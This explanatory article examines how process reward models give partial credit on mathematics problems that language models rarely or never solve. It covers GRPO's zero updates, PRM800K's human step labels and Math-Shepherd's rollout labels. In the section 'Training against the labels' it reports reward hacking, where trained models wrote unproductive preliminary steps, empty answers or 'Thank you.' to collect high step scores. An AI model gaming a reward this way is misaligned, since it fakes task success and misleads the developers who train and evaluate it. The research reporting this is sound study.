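# The source of partial credit in process reward models

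## Step rewards and the tasks a model never solves

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution, mostly solutions that language models write to mathematics or coding problems. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions and to train the language model that wrote them. The simpler alternative is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. An outcome reward gives the same 0 to a solution whose only mistake is in the last line as to one that was nonsense from the start, whereas a PRM can give the first solution partial credit.

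Partial credit sounds most useful on tasks that a model attempts repeatedly without ever getting a right answer, but a PRM has to learn its scores from labelled steps. For the dataset PRM800K, people judged the steps. Since Math-Shepherd, a later dataset, developers have often labelled each step by having a language model finish the solution from there several times and counting the right endings. When no ending is right, the usefulness of this count depends on how models learn from their attempts and on what a step label measures.

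### Training a model on its own attempts

A language model samples its text, so it usually produces a different attempt each time it is given the same problem. The most basic way to train on those attempts is to keep only the ones that end in the right answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-J write out its reasoning for each question in a dataset. They kept the reasoning that reached the known correct answer and fine-tuned the model on it, adjusting the model's parameters to make the kept text more probable. Then they sampled again from the improved model and repeated the cycle. They reported that improvement ends once the model fails to solve any new problems, because a problem with no correct attempt adds nothing to the training set. To address this, they showed the model the right answer and asked it to reason backwards, which added information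 that the failed attempts lacked.

The correct attempts kept for training can come mostly from easier problems. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 attempts at each of 100 counting problems from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts used for training came from the 34 hardest problems, and five problems contributed none.

Reinforcement learning also makes use of the failures. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used methods for reasoning tasks, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem. Each attempt $i$ gets an outcome reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and the method subtracts the group's mean reward to obtain the attempt's advantage:

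$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Many versions also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which changes their scale but not their signs.

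Results differ on how much a model gains from learning from failed attempts as well as correct ones. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with and without the failures. It averaged 52.3% on three benchmarks when it learned from correct attempts only, 56.1% with two technical refinements to that method, and 56.3% with GRPO, which also uses failed attempts. Chaudhry found GRPO ahead by 8 to 11 percentage points, but on one synthetic task and against a correct-only version that sampled its attempts just once, before training. The difference hardly matters for a problem with no correct attempts, because the model learns nothing from it under either method.

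### Eight failures

An appendix to *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a real group of this sort. The problem gives a string made of A, B and question marks, plus a number K, and asks how many ways there are to fill in the question marks so that no K consecutive letters form a palindrome. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, made eight attempts. Four reached the length limit without executing any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed execution. The other three kept running code until they had used all eight turns, and settled on a wrong method.

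So all eight rewards are 0. The group mean is 0/8 = 0, and each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the update for this problem is zero at any learning rate.

The eight failed attempts differed in quality. In the longest, the model began by using brute force to check its reading of the problem against a worked sample, and it got that part right. In several others, it never ran any code. A teacher marking the attempts would probably have awarded a point or two, but the outcome reward cannot record partial credit.

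Leaving out the subtraction does not help when rewards are 0 and 1, since an attempt weighted by a reward of 0 still contributes nothing. If a failure scores −1 instead, the update is no longer zero, but it only pushes the model away from the eight attempts it made, without indicating what would work better. Xiong and colleagues tested a method with that scoring and found that groups of all-wrong attempts did significant harm. Most of GRPO's gain over this plainer method came from ignoring such groups, so the zero update may well be the better of two bad options.

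All-fail groups are common. They made up 24.6% of the 686 groups examined in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, and at the training step that produced the palindrome example, every attempt failed in 31 of 32 groups. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set and solved fewer than half of the problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) calls the obstacle a zero-reward barrier, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls it a "dead zone". The broader term "zero-success problem" also covers training on a model's own correct attempts, which, like training on outcome rewards, provides no learning signal when every attempt fails.

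### Zero so far and zero for good

A model's success rate on a task, $p$, is the probability that one attempt solves it. Developers can't observe $p$ directly, only the number of attempts and successes. A model that fails several times in a row may still have a success rate well above zero.

The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest success rate that the failures leave standing at 95% confidence:

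$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 32 attempts, the bound is about 9%. A model that solves a task one time in eleven will still fail all 32 attempts about 5% of the time. *REIN* (2026) also gives bounds of 31% for 8 attempts, 17% for 16 and 4.6% for 64. A single group of eight failed attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve the task.

A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still solve it with more attempts. Of Chaudhry's 100 problems, 20 had no correct attempt in eight, but only five were still unsolved after 192 fresh attempts at each. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128 and sampled 128 more answers to each. The model solved about 19.5% of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 256 failed attempts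 and treats it as an empirical boundary. "Empirical" seems the right word, because even 256 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 1.2%.

Length limits can also produce zeros. Qu and colleagues point out that cutting off long attempts makes easy problems look hard, and they let attempts run to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) before classing a problem as hard. Five of the eight palindrome attempts hit the length limit, and perhaps one of them would have succeeded with more room.

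For training, a tiny success rate and a true zero look the same on most days and differ in the long run. A group teaches GRPO something only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand and groups of eight, about 0.8% of groups are useful, or one per thousand attempts. This takes a lot of compute, but enough sampling will eventually produce a useful group unless $p$ is exactly zero. A "never-solved task" is one on which no sampled attempt by the model has succeeded, so its true success rate may be zero or only very small.

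### What a step label can mean

A prefix is the problem together with the first steps of a solution. A rollout is one completion sampled from a prefix to a final answer, and the completer is the model that produces rollouts for labelling. The value of a prefix is the probability that a given model reaches the right answer from it. Before any steps are written, the value is the success rate $p$. The step advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it, so a step that makes the right answer less likely has a negative advantage.

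Developers estimate value by sampling $N$ rollouts from a prefix and counting the $K$ that match the answer key. The step's label can be the fraction $K/N$ (a soft label), or it can be 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise (a hard label). The arithmetic above applies to both kinds of rollout label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight rollouts per step, so a label of 0 in their data is compatible with a value of up to 31%. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object to training a PRM on $K/N$ as though it were the true value, because a second round of sampling from the same prefix could give a different count.

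A prefix's value also depends on which model completes it. A weak model may never succeed from a prefix that a strong model nearly always completes correctly. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on rollout labels and found that its scores overestimated how often a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model succeeded.

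Correctness is a different thing to measure. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that states something false or that one would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect. Such a human step label does not depend on whether any particular model could finish the job. (Some datasets also let the annotator call a step neutral.)

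The two meanings can nearly coincide on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on steps labelled only by whether the whole attempt ended in the right answer. On grade-school word problems, its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They cautioned that this might be peculiar to the dataset, which is plausible because a model that can do the arithmetic will usually finish a solution that has started well.

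The palindrome problem shows how a step's correctness can differ from its value. The longest attempt proposed building the strings letter by letter while storing only the last K characters. That plan is sound, and a competent grader would mark the step correct. The model then abandoned the plan and ran a program that stored the whole string so far, which returned zero for every sample. Nobody ran further rollouts from the correct step, but if the model had failed in all of them, the step's value for this model would be zero. Zhang and colleagues note that the reverse can also happen, when a completer reaches the right answer from a wrong step.

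Replacing the completer with a perfect solver would remove much but not all of the mismatch. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a solution with an early mistake followed later by a step that is valid on its own. The prefix ending with that step still has a value of 0, because the early mistake has already spoiled the answer.

The literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) both for models of step correctness and for models of value. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a PRM by the correctness of steps and mentions in a footnote that others define it by value, as Qiao and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name for models of correctness and call the rest value models. According to *SCAN* (2025), a model trained on rollout labels learns the completer's potential to reach the answer, which differs from correctness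 because completers make mistakes.

### Dense and informative

Researchers call a reward dense when it gives a number at every step, but a dense reward is informative only if the numbers differ between good steps and bad ones. Suppose the third step of a four-step solution is wrong. One labeller scores the steps 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, and another scores them 0, 0, 0, 0. Both sets of labels are dense, but only the first is informative. In the second, every step advantage is 0 − 0, the same subtraction as in the group of eight. Scoring every step 1 would also make every advantage zero.

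Rollouts give every step a label, but it is an open question whether those labels are informative on a task the model never completes. They may be, because a rollout that starts late in a solution has less left to do than a full attempt. Some rollouts may therefore succeed where every full attempt failed, and the labels would then record how far an attempt got before it went wrong. However, each rollout is still graded against the answer key, so if none reaches the right answer, every step gets a 0 and the labels add no information beyond the failure of the full attempts.

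## PRM800K, step labels written by people

Human step labels don't depend on whether a model can finish the solution, so they can separate good steps from bad ones even when every rollout fails. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI collected such labels in 2022 and 2023 to test whether they train better reward models than final answers do. The language models in those experiments are long out of date, but researchers still use the OpenAI labels, and how people produced them shows where the labels' information comes from.

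### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the worked solutions in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They then looked for training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, sampled three solutions to each, and asked annotators to mark the first major mistake. The annotators could see the dataset's reference solution, so they did not need to solve the problem. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed the qualification test, and the team later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. The remaining data had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

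The team trained a PRM on these labels and compared it with their outcome reward model, which was trained on outcomes alone. Either model could then choose among 96 sampled solutions to a test problem. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems the system gets wrong. To measure the reasoning error rate, annotators read solutions with the right final answer and counted those with at least one wrong step.

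| Training of the language model | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own attempts that reached the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then steps chosen by the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

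Human step labels made little difference to the final-answer error, which was 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the outcome reward model. The gap in reasoning error is also small compared with the disagreement between raters. The PRM's reasoning error was 0.5% if both raters had to object and 6.5% if one objection was enough. The PRM also learned indirectly from the answer key. The team had only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the parameters of the outcome reward model, which had already been trained with that key.

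The last row of the table comes from a training method that could in principle work on a task that has never been solved. For each step of a solution, the language model proposed 96 candidates, and the one the PRM scored highest was added to the solution. This continued until the model gave an answer or had written 15 steps. The team then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions. The answer key isn't used to choose the steps, so a problem can yield training data even if every ordinary attempt at it has failed.

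The experiment did not test that possibility, because the test problems were easy for the fine-tuned model, which already answered 59% of them correctly on a single deterministic attempt. Training on steps chosen by the PRM raised this to about 66%, and training on the model's own correct attempts raised it to 65%, so the two sources of training data worked about equally well on these problems.

### How people labelled PRM800K

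In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, and to models fine-tuned from GPT-4. One of these models, the generator, wrote every solution that people labelled. Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The main text describes neutral a little differently, as a label for ambiguous cases such as a valid but poor suggestion.

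One record in PRM800K illustrates the rules. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's first two steps restate the task and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeller rated each step neutral. The third step factors 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$, which is actually 320,000. The labeller rated it negative, and labelling of that solution stopped there, although the model had written thirteen more steps, ending in a wrong answer.

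Lightman and colleagues deliberately had labellers stop at the first mistake. A wrong final answer already shows that a solution contains a mistake somewhere, so labels up to the first one add only its location. They wanted that to be the only difference between the process and outcome labels they compared. Stopping there also saved labelling time. Uesato and colleagues had automatically labelled every step after the first mistake as incorrect, whereas most of those steps in PRM800K have no label.

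In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from one they approved. If they rated every candidate negative, they could write their own step. In the second phase, the generator produced whole solutions in advance, and the team chose which ones to show labellers.

The team chose "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for people to label, which the current PRM scored highly even though their final answers were wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so a label on that step would teach it more than a label on an obvious mistake. The team did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Human labelling was too expensive to repeat with a different selection rule, so they simulated it, using their large PRM as the labeller for smaller ones. In the simulation, choosing convincing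 solutions (mostly ones with wrong answers) made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

The full release contains 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, Lightman and colleagues removed the labels they had collected for quality control and those where the labeller could not complete the task. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

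### Correct steps in failed solutions

Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, yet 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, so most of the correct steps must come from failed solutions. If a successful solution carries twice as many labels as a failed one, because labellers don't stop early on it, successful solutions would account for about a quarter of all labels. Even if all of those were positive, about two thirds of the correct steps would still come from failed solutions.

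The dataset therefore contains the kind of partial credit that matters for the zero-success problem, because a labeller can approve six steps and reject the seventh even if the model has never finished a solution from any of them.

The 14.2% understates the generator's success rate because the team sought out wrong answers. In the first phase, when labellers steered each solution from one approved step to the next, 85.1% ended correctly. The 73.1% covers only labelled steps, which leaves out most of what the model wrote after going wrong. PRM800K consists mostly of failed attempts, many of them at problems the generator could solve on another try.

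Lightman and colleagues show a polynomial factorisation problem that the generator solved only 4.5% of the time. In one failed attempt, the generator correctly rewrote $x^8 + 3x^4 - 4$ as $(x^4+4)(x^4-1)$, but in the twelfth step it factored $x^4+4$ as though it were a difference of squares. The PRM, trained on the human labels, caught the mistake at that step. The attempt ended with the answer 0 instead of 10, so an outcome reward would have given no credit for the correct substitution in the early steps.

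### What the labellers knew

The extra information in these labels came from people who knew some mathematics, which could include mathematics the generator was unable to do. Before the second phase, each labeller had to rate 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers also mixed test questions into the ordinary work so they could remove labellers whose quality slipped.

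The step labels also depended partly on the answer key. Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, which sometimes helped them clear up their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one particular method. The team also used the key to select the wrong-answer solutions. A labeller who knows that a solution's final answer is wrong knows there is a mistake to find, which is easier than judging the same steps without knowing the answer.

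Removing unfinished labels affects which problems the dataset covers. If labellers gave up more often on difficult reasoning, as seems likely, PRM800K has fewer labels where they would be most useful for training a model. Lightman and colleagues do not say how many of the removed labels were unfinished and how many were quality checks.

The resulting PRM was tested on choosing among finished solutions. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 newer exam questions with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the gap between them may not be due to the labels alone, but step labels also beat outcome labels in the simulation with identical solutions. Researchers have since compared PRM800K with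 rollout labels on the same base model.

Choosing among finished solutions can help only if one of them is right. The hardest example that Lightman and colleagues show is a trigonometry problem with a success rate of 0.1%, or about two correct solutions in 1,860. The PRM ranked a correct one first, which is impressive, though they say they cherry-picked the example. If none of the solutions had been correct, the PRM could at best have ranked a better failed solution above a worse one. Such a ranking is still useful for training, because it can make the sound steps in the better solution more probable.

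### Ten steps, each right one time in ten

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten when all the earlier steps are correct. Its success rate is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. With groups of eight attempts, GRPO would need about 1.25 billion groups on average to reach the first success, and every update for this problem would be zero until then.

Now suppose that someone labels each step as the model writes it. The model samples a first step, and if the label is negative it samples another. On average the tenth try is correct. It keeps that step and starts sampling the second, and so on. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a sampled step $i$ is correct after a correct beginning. The expected number of tries is then

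$$\frac{1}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_{10}} = 10^{10} \text{ whole attempts,} \qquad \frac{1}{q_1} + \frac{1}{q_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{q_{10}} = 100 \text{ labelled steps.}$$

To solve the whole problem in one attempt, the model must get ten unlikely steps right in a row, so its chance of success is the product of ten small probabilities. With a label after every step, the model can keep each correct step while it samples the next, and the total number of samples needed is only the sum of those needed for each step. After about a hundred samples, this produces a complete correct solution to train on, which the model would almost never have produced by itself.

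Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of this for a simplified language model. The model writes $N$ tokens with $k$ possible choices for each, and only one response is correct. In the worst case, the number of outcome reward queries needed for training grows with $k^N$, whatever the algorithm. With a process reward after every token, it grows with $N \times k$. If $N$ and $k$ are both ten, these terms are again ten billion and a hundred, leaving aside other factors that the two bounds share.

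Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a small synthetic experiment with 128-token responses. Four of its 32 clusters of problems began with a success rate below one in a trillion. Outcome rewards left all four near zero, while process rewards raised their average success rate. Partial credit therefore nearly provided an escape from zero success, but the process rewards were exact by construction, and the paper leaves open how to learn such rewards.

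The ten-step calculation does not contradict a theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), which shows that learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The paper's method infers step rewards by finding values that add up to the observed total for each attempt. The theorem assumes that the data already cover the steps a good model would take, and its error bound grows with the rarity of those steps in the data. When a step counts as the same only if all the text before it is the same, the tenth correct step appears in one attempt out of ten billion, so the bound is uninformative until the data include billions of attempts.

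The calculation also makes generous assumptions. Every label has to be right, and a "correct" step has to be one from which the model can continue with the same one-in-ten chance. A person, or a PRM in their place, has to label each sample as it appears. Training must also make a step reliable from very few examples. Otherwise, the hundred samples would include a solution, but the model wouldn't learn to produce it.

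Every $q_i$ has to be greater than zero. If the seventh step needs a lemma that the model never samples, then $1/q_7$ is infinite, which makes the sum infinite. The labels still give credit for the first six steps, and the model can learn to write them reliably. But every candidate for the seventh step gets a negative label, so the zero-success problem returns for that step. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu exclude this case by having their algorithm draw half its exploratory tokens uniformly at random, so that it eventually tries every possible token. This works when choosing from a short list of tokens, but random tokens will almost never produce a whole line of mathematics such as the missing lemma.

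Uesato and colleagues found that errors rose slightly when they used reward models to choose one step at a time at test time, compared with choosing among whole solutions. In the failures, they often found a point where a valid next step existed but none of the sampled candidates contained it. In many cases, every candidate contained exactly the same mistake.

In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers could get past such a point by writing the missing step themselves. Uesato and colleagues had tried asking annotators to correct the mistaken step, but found it hard to specify the task precisely enough. In both cases the person supplies part of the solution, which provides much more information than a judgment of a step the model wrote.

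### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step can be correct without doing much to solve the problem. In the first phase of PRM800K, solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made, in Lightman and colleagues' words, "frustratingly slow progress towards a solution". This was one reason they changed the procedure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same distinction for step labels in general, which record whether a step is correct but not necessarily whether the model is on the right path.

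The trigonometry problem with a success rate of 0.1% is hard for this reason. It asks for a simplification of $\tan 100^\circ + 4 \sin 100^\circ$. Many identities could be correctly applied, and most attempts fail because it is hard to tell which will help. Correctness labels would be positive for nearly all of these moves, so a search guided by them could continue for a long time without reaching a negative label. In the ten-step example, the labels would no longer pick out the one candidate in ten that leads onward.

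PRM800K's labels partly separate progress from correctness, since a positive step has to make progress and a neutral one doesn't. But a labeller without a reference solution has to guess whether an unfamiliar step will help. When Lightman and colleagues scored solutions, they counted neutral steps as correct. This hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions, where accuracy was 78.2% with neutral steps counted as correct and 77.4% with them counted as incorrect. It could matter much more in training, because a model that gets credit for every correct step can earn it by adding steps that make no progress.

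### Work that people cannot judge

Annotators agree less when mistakes are subtle. This was true even for Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators checked solutions to grade-school problems with a reference solution on the screen. On the training data, two annotators marking the first mistake agreed 92% of the time. On solutions with the right final answer, where they judged whether all the reasoning was sound, they agreed 87% of the time. Most such solutions are sound, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that, was only 0.34 (1 would be perfect agreement).

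Small labelling error rates compound over a long solution. If the labeller in the ten-step example accepts every correct step but also 5% of the wrong ones, then at each position 10% of samples are correct and another 4.5% are wrong but accepted. An accepted step is therefore correct about 69% of the time, and the chance that all ten accepted steps are correct is $0.69^{10}$, or about 2.4%. If the labeller accepts only 1% of wrong steps, that chance rises to about 42%.

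With a 5% error rate, it would take around 41 complete solutions, or some 2,800 sampled steps, to get a correct one. This is still far fewer than ten billion, so imperfect labels can be very valuable. But identifying the correct solution among the 41 requires an answer key. Without one, training would use solutions that are almost all wrong, even though the labeller approved every step.

A PRM can make mistakes beyond those in its human labels. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, two people swap balls between bags, and the solution counts five ways of ending up with matching bags when there are ten. The PRM scored that step as correct. Using that score as a training reward would make the mistake more likely.

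Uesato and colleagues give chip design as an example where step labels would be hard to get. Anyone can measure the area and power consumption of a finished layout, but judging a single design decision takes expert knowledge. Step labels may well also be hard to get for tasks that the best models never solve. People who can judge the steps of a competition problem are fairly easy to find, but there may be nobody who can judge a step in a proposed argument for an unsolved research problem.

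### Training against the labels

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of PRM800K, says the company trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed and did no reinforcement learning, although that wording could suggest they did. They called reinforcement learning a natural next step. They showed that a PRM trained on human labels can recognise good solutions, but did not test whether its scores could help a model with a success rate of zero improve.

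*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its scores as the only reward in reinforcement learning for three models, on about 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before training. It reached 49.3% with the PRM alone and 48.3% with outcome rewards alone, and the runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. So a PRM trained on human step labels can provide all the reward for a training run without anyone checking final answers, at least for a while.

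Training depends heavily on how the step scores are combined. The usual method in reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow it. With that method, training collapsed by training step 25, and the model learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, without going on to solve the problem. This looks like the stalling that labellers had met in the first phase of PRM800K. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so that extra harmless steps earn nothing.

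Even then, every run trained on PRM scores alone eventually ended in reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task. Around step 270, the model began to give empty answers or write things like "Thank you." The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it gave a high score to a harmless remark even when no solution followed. Adding answer checks for one problem in ten kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

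The human labels may contribute to reward hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM trained without human labels also led to reward hacking, but substantially later than one trained on them. The researchers suspected either the training method or overfitting to patterns in the human labels. They then trained a third PRM on the PRM800K solutions by the ordinary method, but with labels from the unsupervised model, and the crudest form of hacking disappeared. This result points towards the human labels.

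All of this training started with models that could already solve some problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 71.8% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems before Cheng and colleagues trained it, and their training problems came from the same dataset that people had labelled for PRM800K. The PRM was therefore scoring solutions to familiar problems, written by a model that was often right. On a never-solved task, the PRM would have to recognise good steps on problems harder than those it had learned from, and researchers would have no correct answers during training to help them tell whether it had begun to reward the wrong thing.

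## Math-Shepherd, step labels estimated from rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label steps, avoiding the cost of human labellers. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimated that potential by having the model finish the solution from that step several times. Nobody has to judge the step itself, because the labelling needs only an answer key, which the standard mathematics datasets already include.

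### From a solution to its step labels

The problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every problem. Without duplicates, this came to about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Peiyi Wang and colleagues then labelled every solution as follows:

1. Cut the solution after step $t$, and keep the problem and steps 1 to $t$ as a prefix.
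2. Sample $N = 8$ completions of that prefix from the completer, a fine-tuned version of the mathematics model LLemma-7B.
3. Compare the final answer $a_j$ of each completion with the answer key $a^*$.
4. Compute the label $y_t$ from the eight comparisons, and move on to the next step.

The paper defines both a hard and a soft label:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

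If two of the eight completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. If none is right, both labels are 0.

The PRM reads the solution and gives each step a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the cross-entropy between its scores and the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big]$$

A step with label 1 adds $-\log r_t$ to this loss, and a step with label 0 adds $-\log(1-r_t)$. Each term is small when the score is near the label.

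Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their Math-Shepherd PRMs on hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a PRM with only two possible labels can be an ordinary language model that predicts one of two special tokens after each step. They found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), instead describes the Math-Shepherd label as the fraction of completions that reach the answer, which is the soft label.

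Two other groups independently developed nearly the same method. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) trained on soft labels and found them slightly better than hard ones. With a Mistral-based model on GSM8K, soft labels reached 80.3% and hard labels 79.2%, each with its best scoring rule. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to logic puzzles as well as mathematics. Each group used one model both to write the solutions and to complete them, whereas Peiyi Wang and colleagues used different models.

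The method takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts at eight per step. To reduce the compute, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced the step-by-step pass with a binary search for the first mistake.

### Gains on problems the model can solve

Peiyi Wang and colleagues used their PRM for reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The model received a reward at the end of every step. For comparison, they also ran PPO with an outcome reward model and fine-tuned the model on its own correct attempts. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral-7B when it answers each test problem once.

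| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Then on its own correct attempts | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Or then PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Or then PPO with the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM raised accuracy on MATH by 4.4 percentage points, and the outcome reward model raised it by 2.7. Both were trained using the same answer key, so the difference presumably comes from the rollouts. If a completer reaches the correct answer in five of eight rollouts after step 3 but in none after step 4, the step labels show roughly where the solution went wrong, which a single outcome label for the whole solution cannot do.

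The PRM was less useful after reinforcement learning had improved the model. Before the training, picking the solution that the PRM scored highest out of 256 solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After it, the PRM's picks solved 41.1% and majority voting solved 42.3%. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suspect that the original PRM was not good enough to supervise the stronger model.

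### Agreement with human judgement

To check the labels, Peiyi Wang and colleagues judged 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched their judgments 86% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The completer in this check was LLaMA2-70B, which is ten times the size of the model that labelled the dataset, and none of the steps came from the harder MATH problems.

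Agreement fell when Math-Shepherd used more than four rollouts. A hard label needs only one success, so each extra rollout gives the completer another chance to recover from a wrong step. If it recovers one time in ten, a wrong step gets the label 1 with probability 34% at four rollouts, 57% at eight and 97% at 32. Soft labels don't have this problem, because more rollouts only make the fraction that succeed a better estimate of the prefix's value.

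In a harder test, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human step labels in PRM800K's test set and found agreement of only 61% to 67%. Agreement for the largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, was 63%. Some of the disagreement again came from rollouts that recovered from wrong steps. Agreement improved for every completer when a second language model discounted rollouts that had reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question.

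If no rollout on a task reaches the right answer, every step is labelled 0, including the correct ones. The labels therefore differ from a human labeller's only on correct steps.

### A rollout is another attempt

Suppose the same model writes both the solution and the rollouts, with the same sampling settings, as in the experiments by Zihan Wang and colleagues. A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so it makes no difference whether the model writes straight through or stops after three steps and continues later from the same text. A sampled prefix plus a sampled rollout is therefore another attempt at the problem. Averaged over the prefixes the model writes, it succeeds with the same probability $p$ as any other attempt.

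Labelling $T$ steps with $N$ rollouts each thus amounts to $T \times N$ further attempts. The expected number of successes among them is $TNp$, and the probability of at least one success can't be higher than the expected number:

$$P(\text{any label is non-zero}) \le TNp$$

For a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step and a success rate of one in a million, the bound is $10 \times 8 \times 10^{-6}$, or 8 in 100,000. All ten labels, whether hard or soft, are therefore 0 in nearly every case.

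The rollouts from one prefix share its steps, so they are not independent. The bound still holds, because expected values add whether or not the rollouts are independent. Sharing steps makes a first success slightly harder to find, since successes tend to cluster on the few good prefixes. Eighty fresh attempts would be at least as likely to include a success. The advantage of rollouts is that they are shorter, because each starts partway through a solution.

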